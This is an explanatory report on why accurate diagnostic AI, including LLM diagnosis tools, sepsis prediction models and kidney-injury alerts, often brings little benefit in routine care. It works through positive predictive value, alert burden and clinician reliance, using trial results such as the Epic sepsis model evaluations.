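# Why accurate diagnostic AI helps less in routine care than in tests: alert fatigue, time pressure and clinician reliance

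## How diagnostic algorithms reach clinicians, and how their accuracy is stated

A diagnostic algorithm is software that uses patient data, such as a scan, laboratory results or a doctor's notes, to estimate which disease the patient has or is likely to develop. Researchers have built such software since the 1950s, and for most of that time doctors were clearly better at the task. On many sets of test cases, the software now does as well as specialists or better. Yet hospitals that install it often see little or no measurable improvement in diagnoses. Part of the reason seems to be that the people who receive the output get too many messages, have too little time to weigh them, and give the software's advice too much or too little weight.

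### The accuracy measures

Take 100 patients, 10 of whom have a certain disease, and an algorithm that either flags a patient or does not.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 81 | 82 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease, here 10 of 100, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the algorithm flags, here 9 of 10, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it leaves unflagged, here 81 of 90, or 90%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are correct, here 9 of 18, or 50%. An algorithm with 90% sensitivity and specificity can therefore be wrong in half of its flags, and its PPV is lower still where the disease is rarer. Developers tend to advertise sensitivity and specificity, but clinicians mostly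 experience the PPV, because they see the 18 flags on the screen and get no notice of the 81 patients correctly left unflagged.

Plain accuracy, the share of all patients whom the algorithm classifies correctly, is a poor measure of performance when most patients are well. The algorithm in the table is 90% accurate, but so is one that never flags anybody.

Many algorithms produce a score rather than a yes or no, so someone has to choose the threshold above which a patient is flagged. A lower threshold catches more of the ill patients but also flags more of the healthy ones. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the score's performance across all possible thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of healthy patients flagged, and the area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. The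 patients in the table form 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs, so an AUC of 0.95 means that the score ranks 855 of them correctly. Ranking the pairs by coin toss would give 0.5. Because the AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones no hospital would use, it doesn't show how many flags a ward will receive at the threshold it uses.

Large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can read notes and write diagnostic advice, are usually tested differently. They produce a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of diseases that could explain the patient's condition, and researchers count how often the true disease is among the first ten entries ("top-10 accuracy") or ranked first ("top-1"). If one entry out of five is right, the four wrong ones typically don't lower the score, although in a clinic each of them might lead to a blood test or a scan.

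### What "expert-level" usually means

When a company or a newspaper calls an algorithm expert-level, the claim is usually based on a study in which researchers gave the software and some doctors the same fixed set of cases with known answers, and the software scored at least as high. Often, someone has already examined the patient, decided which tests to run and written up the findings that matter, which is much of the work of diagnosis.

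*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard-led study published in *Science*, is the most cited recent example. Much of it concerns o1-preview, a model that OpenAI released in September 2024. On 143 teaching puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, o1-preview included the correct diagnosis in its list in 78.3% of cases and ranked it first in 52%. The journal version dropped the word "superhuman" from the title of the preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024).

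The emergency-room part of the study is more informative. It tested o1, the full release that followed the preview, on the records of 76 real patients from a Boston hospital. The team used the text of each record as it stood at three moments: triage on arrival, the first assessment by an emergency doctor, and admission to a ward or intensive care. At each moment, o1 and two senior internal medicine doctors each gave up to five diagnoses. Two other senior doctors scored the lists without being told whether o1 or a doctor had written them, and could rarely guess.

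At triage, o1 named the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 51 patients (67.1%), compared with 42 (55.3%) and 38 (50.0%) for the two doctors. By admission, the figures were 81.6% for o1 and 78.9% and 69.7% for the doctors, and o1's lead over the better doctor had shrunk from nine patients to two.

These records had not been tidied into teaching cases, which makes the result harder to dismiss than a score on such cases, but the task was still narrow. The comparison doctors were internists, not emergency physicians, and both they and the model worked from text alone, without seeing the patients. The two scorers gave the same mark only 54% of the time. Brodeur and colleagues caution that emergency decisions often depend less on naming the disease than on judging who needs care first, where the patient should go and what to do immediately. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction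 to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the computer scientist Gustavo Carneiro similarly noted that the task was to write a second opinion, "not real-time decision-making or patient management". Another expert there, Wei Xing, objected that the study does not analyse which patients the model gets wrong, so its errors might cluster in a group such as the elderly without anyone knowing.

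Researchers at the hospital group Mass General Brigham found that LLMs were good at naming the final diagnosis once the data were complete, but that every model they tested failed more than 80% of the time to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis early in a case. This may contradict Brodeur's finding less than it appears to, because Brodeur's scorers gave full credit to a list that contained the right answer, and judging whether the whole list is appropriate is probably a stricter test.

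Newer models are stronger than o1. Microsoft's MAI-DxO runs an LLM as a simulated panel of doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes its test, which breaks 304 of the *New England Journal* cases into steps. The system has to ask questions and order tests, and a separate language model releases only the information requested. This removes one standard objection to the older studies. *Science* published the latest results in October 2026. *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) reports that the system diagnosed 83% of the cases correctly, and that on data from American emergency admissions it reached 80%, against 47% for doctors. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026) adds that the best scores came with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and that much of the improvement came from the stronger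 underlying models rather than Microsoft's panel arrangement.

The same study illustrates how much a claim of "better than doctors" depends on which doctors are compared. Generalists working without reference material solved 22% of the *New England Journal* cases, and those who could use textbooks and internet searches solved 36%. In practice a specialist or a team would handle cases this difficult, but the comparison included no specialists. Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the hospital that supplied Brodeur's emergency cases, have since begun a study with real patients.

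### The forms in which output arrives

None of these scores involves a clinician using the software. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, assume that such a tool affects the patient only through the clinician's decision. Under that assumption, even an accurate output has no effect if the clinician does what they would have done without it. How the output is delivered determines what the clinician has to do differently.

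The most conspicuous form is the interrupting alert. In this report, an alert is any message that software sends to a clinician unasked, whether or not it interrupts their work. An interrupting alert opens a window over the record that stays there until somebody closes it. Warnings about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can take this form. The clinician can hardly avoid seeing the alert and can close it with one click, but for it to do any good they must also read it, break off what they were doing, decide that it applies to this patient, and then order or cancel something.

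A passive risk score appears in a column of the ward's patient list or on a tab of the record, and changes as new results come in, without requiring a response. The clinician has to open the right page, notice the number, know what value requires action and go to the patient, so a score can be correct for months without anyone acting on it.

Software that analyses images can draw a box or coloured patch over a suspicious area of a mammogram or a frame of colonoscopy video. This saves a step because the clinician is already looking at the image, but they must still judge whether the marked area is disease and keep searching the unmarked areas.

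Radiology departments can also use an algorithm to reorder the reading list, so that a head scan with a suspected bleed moves to the top. This form demands the least of radiologists, who need not agree with the algorithm or even know that it ran, as long as they read the cases in the order given. The only gain is time, and there is none if the queue was already short or if earlier reading does not lead to earlier treatment.

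Some breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram separately, and an algorithm can replace the second. When the two readings differ, someone has to decide between them, and a cancer that only the algorithm found is not followed up unless that person agrees with it. In other departments, a single radiologist records an opinion before seeing the algorithm's reading, and must then be willing to reconsider a decision they have just made.

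LLMs have added two further forms, background checks and chat on request. In a background check, the model goes through notes and orders as clinicians write them and sends a message only when something looks like an error. The clinician does not have to ask for anything, but has to return to a patient whose case seemed settled and change the plan. With chat on request, the clinician has to start the exchange, which requires some doubt and a few free minutes. A doctor who is wrong but confident therefore has no reason to open the chat. Those who do open it must type in the facts that matter, because the answer can be no better than the input, and work out which part of a fluent reply applies to the patient.

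The same algorithm can reach clinicians in several of these forms. A hospital could show a sepsis model's output in a pop-up that interrupts the clinician or in a column of the patient list, and the published AUC would be the same either way.

### Standalone, unaided and assisted performance

Standalone performance is the algorithm's accuracy on its own. Unaided performance is clinicians' accuracy without the algorithm, and assisted performance is the same clinicians' accuracy when they can see its output. Nearly every "expert-level" headline compares standalone with unaided performance, but a hospital that buys the software as an aid for its staff gets assisted performance.

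Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through up to six written cases with either their usual reference sources or GPT-4 (now an old model), which they could consult by chat. The doctors without GPT-4 scored 74% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with it scored 76%. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases, 18 points higher than the doctors without it.

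Simple counting shows why a high standalone figure does not settle the assisted one. Suppose a clinician alone gets 75 of 100 cases right and an algorithm gets 90 right, and suppose that 5 of the algorithm's 10 errors fall on cases that the clinician would have got right. That leaves 20 cases in which the algorithm could correct the clinician and 5 in which it could mislead them. If agreement between the two changes nothing, and the clinician never stumbles on the right answer when both start out wrong, then

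assisted performance = 75 + (correct advice accepted, out of 20) − (wrong advice accepted, out of 5).

A clinician who always copies the algorithm is right 90% of the time. A clinician who accepts all of its correct advice and rejects all of its wrong advice is right 95% of the time, which is better than either alone. A clinician who rejects the correct advice and accepts the wrong advice is right only 70% of the time. The algorithm is 90% accurate in all three cases. A more accurate algorithm would give more correct advice, but the share the clinician accepts depends on other things, including how the advice is delivered, how much time the clinician has and what the clinician thinks of the software.

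*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) collects results from several trials that support this. In a later trial by Goh's group, which tested choices of treatment and further care rather than diagnosis, doctors scored 35.7% unaided and 43.0% with GPT-4, which scored 43.7% alone. Assistance therefore closed nearly all of the gap between the doctors and the model. In a Google trial that used 302 of the *New England Journal* cases, top-10 accuracy was 44.4% for unaided doctors, 51.7% for assisted doctors and 59.1% for the model, so assistance closed about half of the gap. In the 2024 trial, it closed a ninth. These fractions are only a rough guide, because all of the cases were tidy written summaries and the trials used different scales.

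The same clinicians' performance with the same tool can also vary. Wang and Baiocchi point out that a clinician may respond quite differently to an algorithm's advice after long exposure than on first seeing it, and that their decisions without the tool may also change once they are used to having it. They add that a trial that finds no benefit does not always mean the assistance is useless, because sometimes the problem is only how the tool delivers it.

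## From an accurate output to a better outcome: where benefit is lost

Benefit loss is the difference between the gain that an algorithm's accuracy would allow and the gain observed in use. A trial that finds no benefit doesn't show where the gain was lost. To find out, researchers have to split the path from the algorithm's output to the patient's outcome into steps and count how many patients remain after each one.

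### The chain and a worked example

Suppose 100 patients have the disease that an algorithm looks for. The algorithm improves a patient's outcome only if it flags the case, the clinician did not already suspect the disease, the clinician sees the flag in time, the clinician acts on it, and the action helps. Each step has a rate, calculated only among the cases that passed the earlier steps. For example, the response rate is the share of flags that clinicians act on, counting only flags that they saw in time and that identified a disease they did not already suspect. The rates in the table are invented.

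| Step | Rate | Patients left | If sensitivity were 95% | If the response rate were 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Algorithm flags the case | 90% | 90 | 95 | 90 |
| Flag is new to the clinician | 50% | 45 | 47.5 | 45 |
| Clinician sees it in time | 80% | 36 | 38 | 36 |
| Clinician acts on it | 50% | 18 | 19 | 27 |
| Action changes the outcome | one third | 6 | 6.3 | 9 |

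Raising sensitivity from 90% to 95% is hard and halves the number of missed cases, but it helps only about 0.3 more patients per 100. Raising the response rate from 50% to 75% helps three more per 100. Because the rates multiply, the gain depends on the proportional change in each rate, and an algorithm that already finds 90% of cases has little room for proportional improvement.

This assumes that changing one rate doesn't affect the others, but it often does. If the developer raises sensitivity by lowering the threshold, clinicians will receive more false alarms, and if that lowers their response rate from 50% to about 47%, the gain is cancelled. Similarly, when clinicians respond to more flags, the additional ones may be doubtful cases, in which acting helps less often.

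The estimated loss of benefit depends on how much benefit the accuracy is expected to produce. Someone who reads "90% sensitivity" as 90 patients helped would overestimate the loss in this example at 84, because clinicians already suspected the disease in 45 of the 90 and acting helps only a third of the rest. If clinicians had seen all 45 new flags in time and acted on every one, 15 outcomes would have changed instead of six. Better attention and response could therefore recover nine outcomes. Three were lost because nobody saw the flags in time, and six because clinicians saw the flags but did not act on them. Even the first three may have been lost because of how the flags were delivered rather than clinicians' inattention, if the flags were on a tab that nobody had reason to open.

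### Causes that lie outside the clinician

An algorithm may be less accurate in the hospital that bought it than in the study used to promote it. If sensitivity in the example drops from 90% to 60% and clinicians behave as before, four outcomes change instead of six.

The best-documented case is the sepsis model sold by Epic, an American supplier of electronic health records. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, note that the developer reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for an early version, while an outside team found 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays. The model has since improved. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 patient encounters in four American health systems and reports an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92 for the second version, but it also found large differences between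 institutions, so a hospital can't assume that the published figure applies to its own patients.

There may also be no effective treatment for the disease. The last rate in the chain is then zero, and no improvement in the algorithm or the clinician will change the outcome.

### Alerts that repeat what the clinician already suspects

A correct and prompt alert can also be useless because the doctor has already recognised the problem. This is harder to detect than a poor AUC, since the doctor's earlier recognition can make the model look good.

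Yang and colleagues explain that electronic records contain measurements of the patient, but also signs of what the staff think. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood cultures and a lactate test, and a model trained to predict sepsis will learn that patients with such orders often turn out to have it. The model's prediction then partly repeats the doctor's suspicion. Yang and colleagues call this a predictive shortcut. It differs from data leakage, an error in which a model receives information from the future, such as a discharge code. The order was already in the record when the model made its prediction, so a check for leakage finds nothing wrong.

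Developers often report how long before the event their alert fires. Yang and colleagues split that lead time in two:

time from alert to event = (time from alert to recognition) + (time from recognition to event)

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 1 p.m. and orders cultures, a model that uses the order as an input sends an alert at 2 p.m., and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 8 p.m. The alert comes six hours before the patient meets the criteria, but one hour after the doctor suspected sepsis. The six-hour lead time is the doctor's seven-hour lead minus the model's one-hour delay. If doctors' suspicions are always right, a model that only copies them has a perfect AUC of 1 and a lead time of several hours, but adds no new information.

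The evidence is mixed on how far real models depend on this. Yang and colleagues cite a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models that used only administrative data and the activity of the care team, with no laboratory results, vital signs or notes, came close to the published accuracy of models using the full record. They also cite a test of the early Epic model. Its AUC was 0.62 when the researchers counted all predictions made before the patient met the sepsis criteria, and 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they dropped those made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests of that version, and some of this spread probably reflects which predictions the testers counted rather than differences between hospitals.

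The updated Epic model seems to depend much less on this shortcut. When researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, its AUC fell slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. Each model therefore needs its own test for the shortcut, because finding it in one version is weak evidence that the next version has it.

Such tests use an order as a proxy for recognition, but the proxy is imperfect because some hospitals order lactate routinely and a doctor may worry about a patient for hours before ordering anything. Cutting off the later predictions also changes which patients remain and how common sepsis is among them, so the drop in AUC does not measure how much the model relied on the doctors' judgment. An alert that repeats a doctor's suspicion can still be useful. If a junior doctor ordered the cultures, for example, the alert might bring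 the case to a senior colleague who had not heard of it.

In the worked example, the shortcut can raise the model's sensitivity while lowering the share of its detections that are new to clinicians. If the model detects its five extra cases from clinicians' orders, the clinicians already suspected all five, and the number of changed outcomes stays at six. If nobody suspected any of the five, the number rises to about 6.7.

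### The kidney-injury alert trial

Acute kidney injury is a sudden fall in the kidneys' ability to filter the blood. Its only sign is usually a rise in creatinine, a waste product that laboratories measure routinely, and doctors often miss it. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested whether alerting doctors would help. The alert used the standard definition of the condition rather than a trained model. It fired when creatinine had risen by 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours, or to 1.5 times its lowest value of the past week.

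Between March 2018 and December 2019, the software randomly assigned 6,030 patients in six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island to alerts or usual care. In the alert group, a window popped up when anyone who could write orders opened the patient's record. It offered to add the diagnosis to the problem list and linked to suggested tests. Within 14 days, 21.3% of the alert group and 20.9% of the usual-care group had died, needed dialysis or progressed to a more severe stage of kidney injury.

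Inaccurate flagging is very unlikely to have been the problem, because the alert rule was the definition of kidney injury itself, and only 11 patients entered the trial through laboratory errors. Delivery also seems to have worked, since the typical patient entered the trial half an hour after meeting the definition and the typical alert reached seven different clinicians. It is less clear whether the alerts came early enough to help the kidneys, because creatinine can rise hours or days after filtration falls, as Yang and colleagues point out.

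Doctors probably already knew about many of the kidney injuries that triggered alerts. In the usual-care group, where no alert appeared, staff recorded the injury in 63.0% of patients by the end of the stay, compared with 70.0% in the alert group. But these figures are a poor measure of what doctors knew when an alert appeared, because some may have made the diagnosis days later and others may have recognized it at once but never recorded it.

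Clinicians responded only slightly to the alert. Within 24 hours, 38.4% of patients in the alert group had an order for intravenous fluids, compared with 34.8% in the usual-care group. The figures for urine tests were 17.0% and 14.9%, and the two groups saw kidney specialists equally often. Wilson and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a fall in bad outcomes from 24.5% to 19.6%, or about five patients in 100. Across the whole trial, no measured test or treatment differed between the groups by more than about four patients in 100, so the alert could hardly have achieved that reduction even if every extra treatment had worked.

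The benefit of the treatments is also doubtful, because kidney injury has many causes and no proven general remedy, and the alert did not suggest anything specific to the patient. The trial therefore had at least two weaknesses, in the response to alerts and in treatment, and probably a third, because some alerts gave doctors information they already had. Its data cannot show how much each contributed to the failure.

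Later trials separate the links somewhat better. Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023), in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, gave doctors a specific task, which was to reconsider three kinds of drug that may harm the kidneys. Among the 5,060 patients, doctors stopped at least one such drug within a day for 61.1% of those with alerts and 55.9% of those without. Bad outcomes occurred in 23.1% and 25.3% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The most informative result was for a group of blood-pressure drugs, which doctors stopped in 71% of patients with alerts and 62% without, yet outcomes did not change. Clinicians did respond to these alerts, but stopping the drugs does not seem to have helped.

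Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, found much the same in 2,208 patients. An alert combined with a package of recommended care led doctors to diagnose and treat more, but kidney function did not improve. Acting on alerts may still sometimes help. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found that alerts were associated with less worsening of the injury, but not with fewer deaths.

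In *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients*, by contrast, the doctors in charge followed few of the recommendations they were given. The researchers used a machine-learning score to find patients at high risk of kidney injury before it occurred, and sent a kidney specialist to advise on their care. Outcomes were no better, but with so few recommendations followed, the trial hardly tested whether the advice was any good.

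The chain in the worked example leaves out possible harm, which the 2021 trial brought up. At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died within 14 days, against 8.6% with usual care. Wilson and colleagues checked whether the extra fluids, the drugs given, the kind of staff who received the alerts or the number of other alerts those staff were getting explained the difference, and none did. The result rests on only 765 patients and a comparison between hospital types that the team made after the fact, so it justifies further study but does not show that the alerts killed people. It does mean that an overall result of zero might hide benefit in some places and harm in others.

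### The certified-software trial

The second null result comes from ALLIANCE, a trial described in MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026). It tested Prof. Valmed, an LLM-based product that European regulators have certified for medical use. Johannes Knitza of the University of Marburg and colleagues randomly assigned 82 physicians in Germany and Norway to diagnose three written rheumatology cases with or without the product. Only about a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists. The control group could use any resource except an LLM, according to the registry entry that Syfrah reproduces.

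Physicians using the software put the correct diagnosis first in 33.3% of cases, and those using ordinary references did so in 35.0%. The software group took 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 for the other group. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that the groups had scored 22.2% and 23.3%, respectively, before consulting anything, so both improved by about the same amount.

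In ALLIANCE, the software alone put the right diagnosis first in 33.3% of cases, the same score as the physicians who used it, MedPage Today reports. There was practically no gain to lose, because the software was no better than a doctor with a reference book. In Goh's 2024 trial there was a large gain to lose, since GPT-4 alone outscored the doctors it was assisting by 16 points. Yesil Science takes the ALLIANCE result as a sign that the capability of such models "fails to translate into better human decisions", but the trial's figures point to a failure at the first link, the accuracy of the software's output.

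Three rheumatology cases are a small sample, but a larger test gave similar results. *Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology* (Kremer, Langballe and colleagues, 2026) tested the software alone on 60 case descriptions, many of them of rare diseases. Although certified, the software ranked the correct diagnosis first in only 23.3% of cases and among its top five in 51.7%.

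The way physicians used the advice may still have reduced its benefit. Before seeing the software's output, they were right 22.2% of the time. If the software had been right only in cases that they got wrong, a physician who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored about 55%. If the two were right in the same cases, physicians had much less to gain. To tell these possibilities apart, we would need to know who was right in each case before and after the advice, which the overall percentages don't show. Knitza and colleagues found signs of substantial over-reliance in an exploratory analysis, so some physicians may have given up a correct answer for a wrong one.

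The time saved is a real effect, but it is not counted in the chain, which includes only changed outcomes. A doctor who reaches the same diagnosis in less than half the time could use the time saved to examine the patient or to see more patients. An experiment with written cases cannot show which would happen, or whether anyone would be better off.

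## Alert burden: why accurate models still raise mostly false alarms

The worked example of benefit loss counted only patients with the disease. Clinicians also receive alerts about patients without it, and when the disease is rare, these false alerts usually outnumber the correct ones.

### PPV and prevalence

Bayes' formula gives the PPV from three quantities:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

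If 20 of 1,000 hospital patients (2%) will develop sepsis, a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 16 of those 20. It also flags 10% of the other 980, which adds 98 false alerts. Only 16 of the 114 alerts are correct, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is 14%.

Raising the specificity to 95% would halve the false alerts to 49 and raise the PPV to about 25%. Perfect sensitivity would raise the PPV only to 17%, because it would add four correct alerts and remove no false ones. If 10% of the patients developed sepsis instead of 2%, the original model's PPV would be 47%.

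A model can have a higher PPV at one hospital than at another despite lower specificity, if the disease is more common there. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* set the threshold of Epic's current sepsis model separately in four health systems so that it caught 60% of cases in each. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the specificity was 96% and the PPV was 20%. At Oregon Health & Science University, the specificity was only 88%, but the PPV was 26% because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

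A low PPV can also mean that the model is poor, and comparing the PPV with the prevalence helps distinguish a poor model from an accurate one. In the example above, an alert raises the chance of sepsis sevenfold, from 2% to 14%. By contrast, *Evaluation of Sepsis Algorithmic Alerts Among Hospitalized Pediatric Patients in Qatar* describes an alert that flagged 34.3% of children when only 5.9% had confirmed sepsis. Its AUC was 0.49, so it did no better than flagging children at random.

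Whether an alert counts as false also depends on how the disease is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran Epic's current sepsis model silently on 198,494 hospital encounters. Its PPV was 11.4% under the definition most common in research, 6.8% under one that American hospitals use for quality reporting, and 5.9% under one designed for public health surveillance.

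### Repeated firing and several tools at once

The figure of 114 alerts counts at most one alert per patient. Epic's model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, or 48 times in a 12-hour shift, and each calculation can raise a false alarm. If every calculation had a specificity of 99% and the errors were independent, 38% of healthy patients would trigger at least one alert per shift. The real share is lower because scores change slowly, but a patient whose score stays near the threshold can trigger the same alert repeatedly.

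*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* compared two ways of counting a model's false alerts at three Boston-area hospitals. When each hospital stay was counted once, the model produced six false alerts for every correct one. When the researchers instead took the highest recent score every hour and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, there were 24 false alerts for every correct one. The four-system study found a similar gap. It took four to eight high scores to find one patient who developed sepsis at any later point in the stay, and 21 to 35 to find one who developed it within 12 hours. The larger figures probably overstate how many false alerts clinicians see, because many hospitals suppress repeat alerts.

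Suppressing repeat alerts, however, can make predictions less accurate. In the four-system study, silencing the alert for eight hours after it fired would have cut the total number of alerts substantially but left the PPV low. In the Boston data, the same rule reduced the hourly AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, which is close to chance, probably because an early false alert silences a later one that would have come shortly before sepsis began.

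Other tools add their own alerts. Suppose a doctor covers 20 patients for 12 hours, and a tool falsely flags 10% of them and repeats each alert every four hours. The doctor gets six false alerts about two patients. Five such tools, for conditions such as sepsis, kidney injury and falls, produce 30 alerts, which take half an hour at one minute each. If the tools' errors are independent, 41% of patients with none of the five conditions will have at least one false alert. Someone evaluating a single tool would see only six false alerts per shift, which might look acceptable.

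In interviews, staff at three English hospital organisations said one factor that helped them use sepsis alerts well was that the alert did not compete with several others (Honeyford, Cooke and colleagues, 2026, *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts*).

### When answering an alert is worthwhile

A PPV of 14% sounds too low to bother with, but that depends on the stakes. Let B be the net benefit of answering a true alert and C the cost of answering a false one, measured on the same scale. The average gain from answering an alert is then

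PPV × B − (1 − PPV) × C

which is positive when

PPV > C / (B + C).

If B is 10 and C is 1, answering alerts is worthwhile when the PPV is above 1/11, or about 9%, so a PPV of 14% is high enough. Answering all 114 alerts in the example brings 16 × 10 = 160 units of benefit and 98 × 1 = 98 units of burden, so the clinician should answer them even though six out of seven are false.

Now suppose that the staff already knew about eight of the 16 true cases. Answering each of those eight alerts takes as long as answering a false one and adds nothing. Only eight of the 114 alerts are then useful, or 7%, which is below the bar. Answering all of them gains 80 units and loses 106. Ignoring the alerts is then reasonable even for a clinician with no alert fatigue, although the model's PPV is still 14%.

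The NHS interviews fit this calculation. Staff found the alerts less useful as they gained experience, and in units with many senior doctors, such as intensive care. Junior staff said the alerts gave them the confidence to investigate and call a senior colleague. The same alert may therefore be worth answering for a new nurse but not for a consultant on the same ward.

B and C are hard to measure, and they vary. C is small when a false alarm leads only to a glance at the chart, and much larger when it leads to a course of antibiotics the patient does not need. C also rises when the clinician is busy, because time spent on a false alarm is taken from other patients. If C doubles to 2 and B stays at 10, the required PPV rises to 17%, and a PPV of 14% is no longer enough.

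Researchers can avoid choosing one value by drawing a decision curve, which plots a model's net benefit across a range of bars. Dutta and colleagues did this and found a net benefit only where the bar was low, meaning that false alerts did little harm. At a threshold that balanced sensitivity against specificity, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases but flagged 21% of all encounters. When the threshold was raised, at least half of the alerts were still false, even at scores that few patients reached.

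The formula counts every alert not followed by sepsis as false, even if the patient needed attention. *Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting* ran a model on the records of 17,441 past hospital encounters. The model's PPV was 11.0%, but 29.1% of the flagged patients had a sepsis-related test, treatment or outcome within 48 hours, so some of the false alerts probably concerned such patients. However, staff ordered those tests and treatments without seeing any alert, so alerts might have added nothing for these patients.

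A second check before anyone acts on an alert can also raise the PPV. *When Fever Hides Fire*, a review of sepsis recognition in children, cites a study by Gomes and colleagues in which electronic screening alone had a PPV of 2.94%. Adding a clinician's assessment raised the PPV to 42.0% and slightly increased sensitivity. Someone still had to assess the children flagged by mistake, so a second check saves effort only if it is quick or a dedicated team does it.

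### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. The outside test that found an AUC of 0.63, run by Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues, used hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021), the model flagged nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those flagged had sepsis. Even if staff looked only at each patient's first alert, they would have needed to evaluate eight patients to find one case. The model also missed two-thirds of the cases (a sensitivity of 33%).

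These figures imply that about 7% of the patients had sepsis, so an alert raised the chance of sepsis only from 7% to 12%. The first version's PPV was low because the model discriminated weakly, as well as because sepsis was fairly uncommon.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021) reports that the University of Michigan had already paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient, because nurses complained of too many. According to the study, even accurate alerts can be disruptive when resources are short, which means that C in the formula had risen. At another large health system, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, staff acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, though this figure alone doesn't show how many of the ignored alerts needed a response.

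The second version, released in 2022, is clearly better. In the four-system study, which compared the two versions at the same sensitivity of 60%, the PPV rose from 7–14% to 13–26%. That reduced the number of false alerts for each correct one from about six to 13 to about three to seven. Most alerts are still false in all four systems, and the study may overstate the model's accuracy somewhat, because the alerts were live at the time and may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers then used to identify sepsis.

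The model's score in the first hour is also unreliable without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour without a blood count, and the study excluded them. Counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

Hospitals cannot simply copy each other's settings, because the score that caught 60% of cases was 14 in one health system and 37 in another. Libnanews' *À l'hôpital, une alerte IA ne suffit pas pour repérer le sepsis* (2026), a news report on two evaluations of sepsis alerts, also stresses local validation and tracking false positives. As of August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, on the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

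### Sepsis alerts followed by lower mortality

The threshold calculation shows that an alert with a low PPV can still be useful. In several places, deaths fell after hospitals introduced a sepsis alert.

The best-known British case is a London hospital network whose sepsis alert uses fixed rules rather than a trained model. *Evaluating a digital sepsis alert in a multi-site hospital*, by Honeyford, Costelloe and colleagues, lists the signs the alert checks for, including a temperature above 38.3°C, a heart rate above 95, and low blood pressure. Many patients without sepsis have a fever and a fast pulse, and according to the 2026 NHS report, tools of this kind often have high sensitivity but low specificity. The share of alerts that were correct (the PPV) was therefore probably low.

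*Evaluating a digital sepsis alert in a London multisite hospital network* (Honeyford, Cooke and colleagues, 2019) compared patients whose alerts staff could see with patients whose alerts nobody saw. This was possible because the network switched the alert on in phases and ran it silently until then. With visible alerts, the odds of dying in hospital within 30 days were 24% lower (odds ratio 0.76, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.84). Among emergency patients who needed antibiotics, the odds of getting them within an hour of the alert were 71% higher.

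The comparison is better than a simple before-and-after study because patients in both groups had triggered the same rules. But the study did not assign patients at random, and the alert was not the only change. Health Data Management's *Digital alert helps speeds sepsis treatment in test at London system* mentions a care pathway that clinicians could launch from the record once they had confirmed their suspicion. Honeyford and colleagues say they do not know whether the alert itself helped or whether it prompted wider efforts to improve care.

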